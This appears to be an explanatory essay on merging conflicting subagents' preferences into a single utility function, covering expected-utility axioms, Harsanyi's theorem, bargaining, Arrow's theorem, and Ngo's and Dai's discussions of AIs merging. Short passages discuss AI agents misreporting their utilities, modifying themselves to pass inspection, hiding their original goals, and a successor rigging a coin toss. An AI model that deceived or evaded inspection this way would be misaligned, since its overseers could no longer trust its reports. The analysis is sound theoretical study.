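# Merging the preferences of conflicting subagents into one utility function

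## What it means for a divided agent to have one utility function

Economists and decision theorists usually describe an agent with a single utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. But many agents have parts that want different things. Two partners can have different plans for the household they run, and one person can want both a high income and a lot of free time. The problem of merging preferences is to determine when a single utility function can still describe such an agent. Economists have studied it as a problem of group choice, and philosophers as a problem of conflicting values. It also comes up in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents mathematically and developed largely around AI safety.

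In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Part of her wants security and part of her wants music. Each part is a subagent, meaning a part of an agent, or a member of a group, that has its own preferences. Can one set of preferences represent both? If so, how much weight does the merged function give to music relative to security? And how would the two parts arrive at that function, when each would rather have its own?

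### From preferences to numbers

In the standard theory, preferences come first and utilities are numbers that represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Any three numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent that ranking, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 1,000.

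Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough to compare gambles in general. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now beats the first.

Frank Ramsey, and after him John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got more informative numbers by asking about lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. We can offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. This equals the lottery's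 expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

This procedure takes for granted that the agent judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what an agent's preferences have to be like for that to be true. They need four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. (Asked about Cardiff and a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, the agent always has an answer, even if the answer is "equally good".)
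- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. (Someone who likes Cardiff more than Bangkok and Bangkok more than Amsterdam likes Cardiff more than Amsterdam.)
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. (Here, the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff.)
- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into two lotteries never changes which the agent prefers. (Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, Amsterdam on tails".)

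The theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A divided agent, such as a household or a torn person, that violates even one axiom therefore has no such function, however sensible its choices look.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, and utilities don't measure how good an outcome feels. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that argues against the fourth axiom, says that people misread "maximises expected utility" as "averages felt value over what might happen". The function's curvature represents the agent's attitude to risk. If the security subagent's utility flattens out at high salaries, we can infer which gambles over salary it would refuse, but not how much it would enjoy the money.

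The axioms also have critics. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, which violates continuity, although the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais introduced a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In the version in *On The Independence Axiom*, most people prefer one million euros for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function u fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 u(1m) to be greater than 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

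One reply, which John Broome has defended, is that the outcomes need a fuller description, because ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply ending up with nothing. That saves the axiom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that redescribing outcomes this way would reconcile almost any pattern of choice with it. *On The Independence Axiom* argues instead that the choices are rational, because the shared 89% provides certainty in one case but not in the other. This position has to answer Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and chooses, at each stage, by looking only at what is still possible. The essay keeps the first condition and gives up the second. That option will matter for groups, because their members often care about what might have happened.

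### Why the two parts' numbers cannot simply be added

The 0 for Amsterdam and the 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If we had used 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the new function would represent the same preferences. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the preferences it represents.

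This is a problem only when there is more than one agent. Suppose two people rank the three cities the same way and are both indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery. Their utility functions can then be identical, even though one of them might love Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities. The axioms don't provide a common unit for comparing the strength of their preferences, even if both sets of preferences belong to subagents of a single person.

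Give the would-be lawyer or clarinettist five options, with invented utilities for her two subagents:

| Option | Security subagent | Music subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a temporary job | 2 | 1 |
| Teach law | 6 | 4 |
| Join a law firm | 10 | 2 |
| Join an orchestra | 3 | 8 |
| Practise law part-time and play in an ensemble | 7 | 6 |

If we add the columns, the part-time arrangement wins with 13, ahead of the law firm with 12 and the orchestra with 11. Multiplying the music column by three doesn't change the music subagent's preferences, but the orchestra now wins with 27, against 25 for the part-time arrangement and 16 for the law firm. Moving a column's zero doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every total by the same amount. So anyone who adds the columns has already decided, perhaps without noticing, how much each subagent counts.

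Some comparisons stay the same under any change of units. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Going from teaching law to the part-time arrangement is one, since it raises one subagent's utility from 6 to 7 and the other's from 4 to 6. Going from teaching law to the law firm isn't, because it makes the music subagent worse off. The Pareto frontier consists of the attainable combinations of expected utilities from which no Pareto improvement is possible. In the table, the law firm, the orchestra and the part-time arrangement are on it, along with some lotteries between them. A coin flip between the law firm and the orchestra is not, because it gives the subagents expected utilities of 6.5 and 5, and the part-time arrangement gives both of them more.

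The disagreement point is what each subagent gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is the temporary job, with utilities of 2 and 1, assuming she stays there while she is undecided. Two business partners usually have an obvious disagreement point, since they can go their separate ways. It is less clear what the parts of one person would get without an agreement, and anyone modeling bargaining inside a person has to specify it.

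### Indifference and missing preferences

Her subagents disagree about the law firm and the orchestra, so she as a whole may be indifferent between the two careers, or she may not rank them at all. Adding a dollar to the lawyer's salary would show which. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the law firm. If she still has no preference, she doesn't rank the two careers.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. A utility function cannot represent a missing preference. Assigning equal numbers to unranked options doesn't work, because the law firm and the law firm plus a dollar would both have the orchestra's number and would therefore be equal to each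 other. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay about whether agents with unranked options tend to become ordinary utility maximisers, considers equal numbers for pizza toppings and runs into a similar problem.

*Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the test assumes a form of transitivity, namely that anyone who prefers one option to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, must prefer the first to the third. Let x be the law firm, x+ the law firm with the extra dollar, and y the orchestra. She prefers x+ to x, so if she were indifferent between x and y, she would have to prefer x+ to y. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent between x and y. Without the transitivity condition, she could be indifferent between the orchestra and either version of the law firm and still prefer x+ to x. Her ranking would then be complete and free of cycles,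 but not transitive.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) identifies the same weakness. It holds that the argument can count against completeness only if one already has an independent reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity.

That objection is fair if the question is which axiom to blame, but it matters much less for merging. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires both axioms, so a person whose preferences really fit the pattern has no utility function, whichever axiom she violates.

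The serious objection is that she doesn't really have the pattern. Perhaps one career is better by her own standards and she can't tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as Broome and others argue about value, so that one career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which. A single function might then fit her, though nobody could yet say which one. Chang holds that such options are comparable by a fourth relation, being "on a par", but that doesn't help us assign them numbers, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Economists who define preference as whatever the agent chooses get completeness automatically, because she has to do something. Most philosophers reject that definition and treat preference as a judgment that explains the choice.

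A standard way to represent incomplete preferences in decision theory is to use a set of utility functions instead of one. For this person, the natural set is the two columns of the table. If she prefers one option to another exactly when neither function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher, then her preferences are the Pareto improvements. The law firm and the orchestra stay unranked, with or without the dollar. Merging her subagents means replacing the set with a single function that keeps all her existing preferences and adds the missing ones. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, think rationality requires only that this be possible, not that she do it.

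### Existence, adoption and real parts

People who say that an agent's parts merge into one utility function may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a merged function exists. This is trivial for the table, because any weighted sum of its columns with positive weights satisfies all four axioms and ranks some point on the frontier highest. Harsanyi's theorem, which the next section covers, gives conditions under which every merged function has this form.

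The claim that rational subagents would adopt such a function is stronger. Every other option in the table is a Pareto improvement on the temporary job, but the security subagent might hold out for the law firm and the music subagent for the orchestra, and she would stay where she is. Nobody would be exploiting her, but she would be passing up a gain that leaves neither subagent worse off. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes being exploitable from passing up gains, and one of its speakers concedes that a system need not have a utility function just because nobody can pump money out of it. To have one, the system must also never pass up free money.

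*Why Not Subagents?* argues that systems with incomplete preferences "will tend to contract/precommit in ways which complete their ...", so that only a bargaining problem remains. A reply to the essay objects that it considers just one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent short-sightedly rejects any trade that some subagent ranks below what the agent already has. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and claims that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies if they don't maximise expected utility.

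Subagents that want a deal need an agreement that is binding, meaning it will be carried out even when one party would later gain by breaking it. They also need an incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each participant does best by reporting its preferences truthfully and following the rules. Adding up reported utilities is not incentive-compatible, because the music subagent could get the orchestra by tripling the utilities it reports.

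The last claim is that the parts are real components and not just a description of behaviour. *Why Subagents?*, an essay that argues for modelling people as committees, shows that if an agent has finitely many options and its preferences never run in a circle, one can represent it as a committee of utility maximisers who must all agree to any change. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this result is about representation, and it would also hold for a person who had no separate parts and simply hadn't made up her mind. The essay treats whether the parts are real as an open empirical question. It describes an imagined AI that reads preferences off a complete scan of a brain's connections, and conjectures that the AI would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one.

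*Coalitional agency* also assumes that the goals inside an agent bargain with each other, have something like a sense of self-preservation, and can make binding agreements more or less easily depending on outside incentives. It infers that even a "dumb" subagent could keep significant influence while others become highly intelligent, because it locked that influence in early. An agent's choices could fit the committee description perfectly even if the agent contained no goals that behave this way.

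## Two cake-lovers who become one agent: the weighted sum

The standard way to merge subagents' utility functions is to take a weighted sum, multiplying each subagent's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results. Most people who propose this rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). People often conflate the theorem with a geometrical argument about the Pareto frontier, which has weaker premises and a weaker conclusion. The difference matters when two agents want the same cake.

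### Harsanyi's theorem

Applied to an agent with subagents, the theorem has three premises:

- Each subagent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so each has a utility function.
- The merged agent satisfies the four axioms too.
- Whenever every subagent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent. (This is a Pareto condition. It prevents the merged agent from having concerns that none of its subagents has.)

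The merged agent's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the subagents' utility functions, up to an added constant (the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary). The version of this result in Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* covers any set of two or more alternatives and all lotteries over them.

With only these premises, some weights could be zero or negative. An agent that wanted only to thwart Alice would give her utility a weight of −1, and it would still be indifferent whenever she was. We can rule this out by strengthening the Pareto condition to require that the merged agent prefer one lottery to another whenever it is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. Then all the weights are positive.

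Harsanyi's own proof uses some unintuitive algebra. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses an example with fruit. Their proof is about moral goodness rather than a merged agent's preferences, but the steps are the same. Suppose Ann and Bob will each get one piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility to 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. Let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.6 and Bob's utility for a strawberry be 0.8. The merged agent's utility is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. We want to find its utility for Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry.

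1. Compare two lotteries that depend on a coin toss. In the matched lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way. Both are indifferent, so the merged agent is indifferent.
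2. The merged agent judges lotteries by expected utility, and two coconuts are worth 0 to it. Its indifference therefore means that "apple and strawberry" is worth as much as "apple and coconut" plus "coconut and strawberry".
3. Now hold Bob's coconut fixed. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), and nothing changes for Bob, so the merged agent is indifferent as well. If it assigns 0.7 to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, it must assign 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob.
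4. The same reasoning works for Bob. If the merged agent assigns 0.3 to a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob, his strawberry adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The merged agent's utility is 0.7 times Ann's utility plus 0.3 times Bob's, or 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66. Applying the argument to two bananas shows that the weights must add up to 1 on this scale.

A subagent's weight is the value the merged agent puts on giving that subagent its best outcome while the other gets its worst. The theorem doesn't determine these weights or supply the missing common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that adding different people's goods directly would be as nonsensical as adding lengths to masses, but that the theorem avoids this because the weights have already converted each person's scale into the merged agent's. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they were comparing people's utilities,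 even without a factual basis for the comparison.

The fruit proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's proof relied on a similar assumption, which he stated only in 1992, after Resnik had pointed it out in 1983. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it, more than one set of weights may fit. For example, if two subagents have identical preferences, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same merged agent as weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

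The argument depends mostly on the first step. The matched lottery treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands, while the split lottery always leaves one of them with a coconut. A merged agent that cared about equality would prefer the matched lottery, but the Pareto condition forbids this because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the condition for certain outcomes but not for lotteries. That is a reasonable position for a moral judge who looks at how people's lives turn out. It is harder to defend in a voluntary merger, because Ann and Bob must both agree to it, and they have no reason to accept a lottery that they both consider worse than another available one.

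### The frontier argument

Subagents negotiating a deal mostly care about the plan the merged agent will carry out. They may not care whether that agent has well-behaved preferences over lotteries it will never face. The only assumption in the frontier argument is that they choose a plan on the Pareto frontier, which is natural to expect, since otherwise they would be passing up a Pareto improvement.

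The would-be lawyer or clarinettist from earlier has a security subagent and a music subagent. The law firm gives them utilities of 10 and 2, practising law part-time and playing in an ensemble gives them 7 and 6, and the orchestra gives them 3 and 8. We can plot these pairs as points, with security on the horizontal axis and music on the vertical axis. If lotteries are available, she can also reach every point on the straight line between any two of them. For instance, an even lottery between the law firm and the part-time arrangement gives her subagents expected utilities of 8.5 and 4. The attainable set is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

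If the set of attainable points is convex, we can draw a straight line through any point on its frontier with no attainable points beyond the line. For some pair of weights, all the points on the line have the same weighted sum, and only points beyond it have a higher one. So every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

For the woman in the example, moving from the law firm to the part-time arrangement costs 3 units of security and gains 4 of music, which is an improvement if the weight on music is more than three quarters of the weight on security. Moving on to the orchestra loses another 4 units of security and gains only 2 of music, which is an improvement if the weight on music is more than twice the weight on security. If the ratio of the two weights is between three quarters and two, she takes the part-time arrangement. Tripling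 the music column made her choose the orchestra because it had the same effect as raising this ratio above two.

The argument fails without lotteries. Suppose the part-time arrangement gave her subagents only 5 and 4.5. No other single option would be better for both, but no weights would select it. The law firm has a higher weighted sum whenever music counts less than twice as much as security, and the orchestra does whenever music counts more than four sevenths as much. At least one of these conditions always holds. With lotteries, a coin flip between the law firm and the orchestra gives 6.5 and 5, which is better for both subagents, so the part-time arrangement would no longer be on the frontier.

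The argument shows that some weights fit the plan she has already settled on. It doesn't show that she found the plan by maximising a sum with those weights, or that the same weights will fit her next choice. Suppose her subagents' utilities are comparable, and they always agree on the option that gives them the highest equal utilities. With all the options available, they choose a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the part-time arrangement and a 1/6 chance of the orchestra, which gives each of them about 6.33. This maximises a weighted sum in which music counts twice as much as security. Now suppose the part-time job disappears. They choose a lottery between the law firm and the orchestra that gives each of them about 5.69, which fits a weighted sum only if music counts 7/6 as much as security. Both choices are on the frontier, and her subagents want the same things as before, but no single weighted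 sum fits both.

Harsanyi's theorem rules out this kind of behaviour, because a merged agent that satisfies the axioms has the same utility function for every set of options. So the frontier argument can't replace the theorem for predicting what a merged agent will do next. The frontier argument also assumes that the subagents agree about the probabilities, as they do in all the cases in this section.

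### Alice, Bob and the cake

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used a simple case to argue that a weighted sum of utilities is a bad way for agents to combine. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in how much cake they get, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. If their merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided.

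Suppose there are ten cakes. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving them five each has a weighted sum of 5, while giving Alice all ten has a sum of 5.1. Bob would get nothing, so he wouldn't agree to merge. If the weights are equal, every division has a sum of exactly 5. The merged agent might give them five each, but a bribe of a few crumbs would be enough to make it give all ten to either of them. Even if Alice and Bob had agreed on five each, the merged utility function would not favor that division over any other.

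Ngo thinks Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, which a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent. But a merged agent that strongly dislikes unequal divisions can choose an option that both of them consider worse. For example, it would choose five cakes each over a coin toss whose winner gets 10.2 cakes. Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, because their utilities are linear and each expects 5.1 cakes from it.

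*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about what utility function to give an AI that acts on humanity's behalf, concludes that people who want the function to include a term for equality should give it up. It argues that our intuitions about how to distribute good things may mislead us about how to distribute utility, and that the theorem's premises are so basic that we should trust them over those intuitions when the two conflict.

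Much of what seems wrong with Ngo's case comes from picturing Alice and Bob as people, who get tired of cake. Suppose instead that each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get. Their utilities then add up to about 4.47 if they get five cakes each, but only 3.16 if one of them gets all ten, so a merged agent with equal weights divides the cakes equally without any term for fairness. If Alice has twice Bob's weight, she gets eight cakes and he gets two. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the division, and nobody's share suddenly drops to zero.

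Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. An Alice with square-root utility would take four cakes for certain over an even chance of ten or none, and a merged agent built from people like her avoids unequal divisions of cake. An Alice with linear utility would take the gamble over any guaranteed number of cakes below five. A merged agent built from people like her has no reason to care about inequality, because its subagents don't mind the corresponding risk.

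The claim about the premises is less convincing. One premise is that the merged agent satisfies independence, and people who want fairness between subagents dispute whether it should.

A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that Ngo hadn't really got into the mindset of an agent with linear utility. Such an agent will accept getting nothing half of the time if it gets slightly more than twice what it could have had for certain the other half. Suppose that when Alice and Bob merge, they have a budget of 10 and know that a cake will cost 1 for one of them and 2 for the other, but each is equally likely to get the lower price.

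| Rule | Cakes for the cheap one | Cakes for the expensive one | Expected cakes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the budget evenly | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Merged agent, equal weights, linear utilities | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Merged agent, equal weights, square-root utilities | 6.67 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

If their utilities are linear, both prefer the merged agent's 5 expected cakes to the 3.75 they would get by splitting the budget. One of them will end up with nothing, but neither knows which, and an agent with linear utility is indifferent to that risk. If their utilities have diminishing returns, the merged agent buys some of each agent's cake, but more of the cheaper kind. This yields fewer cakes in total than buying only the cheaper kind, but both agents prefer it to that and to splitting the budget.

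Uncertain costs also solve the problem with the crumbs. The weights no longer have to be exactly equal, because the merged agent with linear utilities spends everything on whoever's cake is cheaper as long as neither has more than twice the other's weight. Alice gets all the cake regardless of the cost only if her weight is more than double Bob's.

Ngo accepted this but raised a different objection, that the deal works for idealised bargainers and fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He had already argued that subagents have a reason to lie, since in general the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask. Fixing the scales doesn't help much. Suppose Alice and Bob must both report a utility of 0 for no cake and 1 for ten cakes, and both really have square-root utilities. If they are honest and cakes cost the same for both, they get five each. If Alice claims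 that her utility is linear, the merged agent gives her 7.5, because it thinks she still wants more cake when Bob is nearly satisfied.

They can also lie about how hard it is to provide them with cake. Ngo says each would exaggerate the difficulty. With equal weights, each has an incentive to understate it instead, because the cake goes to whoever seems easier to provide for. Exaggerating would make sense if they set the weights to compensate whoever expects to be harder to provide for. They have a reason to lie in either case, so Ngo's objection still holds.

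In *trade or merge?*, a post to SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations that can either trade or merge. Corporations that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements, and a merged corporation has to keep its managers and employees in line. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it. Dai speculated that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI for this reason.

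But checking that the new machine has the agreed function doesn't show that each agent reported its original function honestly. Ngo gives the example of an agent that claims to get very angry if it doesn't get cake. Even if this starts out as a bluff, the agent might find it worthwhile to modify itself so that it really does get angry, and then it would pass any inspection. Dai, who took part in the same discussion, suggested that the two sides could work out each other's original goals from historical records, such as records of how each was trained. Ngo doubted that this is easy when the agent hiding its original goals is about as intelligent as the one trying to discover them.

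Ngo also thinks the loser will renege. If cake for Bob turns out to cost more, he will get none from the merged agent, but he could buy 2.5 cakes by taking back his half of the budget. Dai's proposal rules this out because Bob hands everything over and shuts down. If Bob still exists, something other than the utility function has to hold him to the agreement.

His last worry is about outsiders. Suppose Bob's cakes cost 1 and Alice's cost 2, but a friend of Alice's offers to sell the merged agent cakes for 0.9 each on condition that Alice eats them. The merged agent now spends the whole budget on Alice, including the half that came from Bob. It gets 11.1 cakes instead of 10, so it does better by its own standards. But Bob agreed to a gamble on cake prices, and Alice's friend decided the outcome.

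Another commenter defended the weighted sum with a version of the frontier argument. If a proposed merger isn't on the frontier, both agents would prefer some other merger, and the mergers on the frontier are the ones that maximise a weighted sum, with a coin toss where the frontier is flat. Ngo answered that the frontier may be out of reach. A married couple who divide up their decisions will sometimes act inconsistently, which wastes opportunities. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while considering the other's wishes, but the other spouse would be unwise to trust this arrangement. So agents may accept some waste to keep some control, and Ngo proposes that coalitions be decision procedures that let each part keep some control.

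The commenters and Ngo are partly addressing different questions. The commenters are right that the original cake example shows no flaw in weighted sums as a description of what Alice and Bob would want from an ideal merger, but Ngo is right that a weighted sum isn't a method for achieving that merger.

### Paperclips and staples

In the cake example, the weighted sum still works for ideal agents because either costs or diminishing returns cause the cake to be divided. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written two months after Dai proposed that AIs would merge, describes a case where neither helps. One machine wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise.

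They can't both succeed, since together they would need 120% of the universe, but they can both fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by each converting half. So they can gain from cooperating. Suppose that if they fight, each has a 30% chance of reaching its goal, and there is a 40% chance that neither does. If they pool their resources, the merged machine has a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or a 90% chance of reaching the staple goal, depending on which it pursues.

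A merged machine with equal weights makes paperclips, because 0.95 is greater than 0.90. It never alternates between paperclips and staples, because that would lower its expected utility. The staple machine foresees this, so it refuses to merge and takes its 30% chance in a war. Raising the staple goal's weight doesn't lead to a compromise, because once it is more than 95/90 times the paperclip goal's weight, the merged machine always makes staples and the paperclip machine refuses to merge.

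The cake merger avoided this because nobody knew whose preference would be easier to satisfy. If the two machines merged before learning which goal was easier, and both goals were equally likely to be the easier one, equal weights would give each machine about an even chance of getting its goal. Dai's example assumes that they already know, so no weighted sum reliably gives each of them an even chance, because the merged machine only does what scores highest.

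Dai concluded that rational AIs may refuse to merge into a rational AI and yet agree to merge into an irrational one. Commenters have proposed a repair in which the two machines hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. With a fair coin, the paperclip machine has a 47.5% chance of reaching its goal and the staple machine has a 45% chance, so both are better off than in a war.

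The coin can be biased. Dai says each machine should insist on a chance of success close to 50%, but what a machine will accept depends on what it would get without a deal. Suppose the paperclip machine would win a war 60% of the time, against 20% for the staple machine. The paperclip machine would reject a fair coin, but a coin that favours it 70 to 30 gives it a 66.5% chance of success and its rival a 27% chance, so both gain. The odds of the toss adjust the deal to each machine's strength, which we might have expected the weights to do.

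The same method works whenever there are finitely many options. Every point on the frontier is then either a corner or a mixture of corners, and each corner is the only maximiser of some weighted sum. So the subagents can reach any point on the frontier by randomly choosing which weighted sum their successor will maximise. If the frontier is curved, as it is for Alice and Bob with diminishing returns, they usually don't need to randomise.

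But is the result of the toss a single expected-utility maximiser? After the toss it is, since the successor wants only paperclips or only staples and satisfies every axiom. (Whether it deserves to be called a merged agent is another matter. It gives the loser a weight of zero.)

Before the toss, the pair violates independence if we treat it as one agent that prefers the toss to both certain outcomes, paperclips and staples. Suppose the pair likes paperclips at least as much as staples. Independence requires that ranking to hold when a 50% chance of paperclips is mixed into each option, so the pair must like certain paperclips at least as much as the even toss. The same argument works if it likes staples at least as much as paperclips. An agent that satisfies independence therefore can't prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser can still take risks, such as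 preferring a gamble on ten cakes or none to a certain six, but it can't prefer that gamble to a certain ten.

One could still try to give the pair a utility function in two ways. The first is to choose weights that make it indifferent between the two goals. If the staple goal's weight is 95/90 times the paperclip goal's, the toss is as good as any other option, so a maximiser could choose it. But if the chance of reaching the paperclip goal falls from 95% to 94%, an agent with those weights switches to staples for certain, while the two machines would still rather toss a coin. The weights that fit the first choice no longer fit the second, as happened when the part-time job disappeared.

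The other way is to include the coin in the outcomes. Define a utility function that gives 1 for paperclips after heads, 1 for staples after tails, and 0 for everything else. An agent with this function follows the coin and satisfies all four axioms, both before and after the toss. However, its function isn't a weighted sum of the two machines' functions. The machines care only about what gets made, not how the coin landed, whereas this agent prefers paperclips after heads to paperclips after tails, which violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. The agent might also have a reason to rig the toss. If it succeeds 95% of the time after heads and only 90% of the time after tails, it would prefer heads, and the staple machine would need to keep it from influencing the coin.

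The most natural way to describe the repair is as a contract between two machines, each with its own utility function. There is no merged agent before the toss, and no agent involved ever violates an axiom. This is a good answer to Dai's practical problem, provided that the loser can't back out. It is less helpful for an agent that was never two separate parties. A person with conflicting subagents has to act before she tosses the coin as well as after, and if she prefers tossing it to either career it might select, her preferences before the toss don't fit any utility function over careers.

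*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the surprising part of Harsanyi's theorem is the linear form of the group's utility function, since the function's existence already follows from assuming that the group satisfies the axioms. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that a coalition of rational agents will become an expected-utility maximiser is therefore assuming the conclusion. Dai's machines each have a utility function, and neither would accept a deal that both consider worse than another. Yet no weighted sum of their utilities ranks the plan they would sign above all the alternatives.

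## A person torn between two moral theories: where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights in the sum. Alice and Bob could negotiate theirs. A person who is unsure which of two moral theories is true can start from her credence in each, the probability she assigns to its being true. But each theory's unit of utility is arbitrary, and she can't use her credences to convert one unit into the other.

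Suppose she has inherited some money and wants to give it away. She has 50% credence in a human theory, which counts only the welfare of people, and 50% in an animal theory, which counts the welfare of all animals, people included. The utilities here are invented:

| Option | Human theory | Animal theory |
|---|---|---|
| a: build a hospital | 1 | 0.11 |
| b: vaccinate poor farmers' livestock | 0.5 | 0.6 |
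| c: campaign against factory farms | 0 | 1 |
| No agreement: leave the money in the bank | 0 | 0 |

### If she has only rankings

Suppose first that she knows only how each theory orders the options. She wants a rule that takes any two rankings of three or more options and returns one complete and transitive ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule, for any number of rankings from two upwards, satisfies all of these conditions:

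- Unanimity: if every theory ranks one option above another, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two options depends only on how the theories rank those two.
- No dictator: no single theory gets its way on every pair, whatever the others recommend.

With two theories the proof is short. Suppose they disagree about a and b, and the rule follows the human theory, putting a above b. By independence, it must do this wherever the theories place c. Now suppose the human theory ranks the options a, b, c and the animal theory ranks them b, c, a. The rule puts a above b, and by unanimity it puts b above c, so it must put a above c. Only the human theory ranks a above c, so the rule now follows that theory on a second pair. Repeating the step with other rankings shows that the rule follows the human theory on every pair. If the rule instead ties a and b,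 b is still above c, so a must be above c and the rule follows the human theory on that pair. The same steps then show that it follows the human theory on every pair, including a and b, which contradicts the tie.

The proof of Arrow's theorem doesn't require the rankings to belong to different people. *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, 1986) applies the theorem to a single person with several points of view. The title refers to Faust's complaint that he had two souls in his breast. In a blog post about divided minds, Vienneau (2009) quotes Bismarck's remark that he had "a whole squabbling crowd" in his.

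The mathematician Kenneth May had already looked for the problem in real people. In 1954 he reported asking 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the best looking and the third the richest, and each came second on one of the other two criteria and last on the other. A student who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Seventeen of the students made circular choices.

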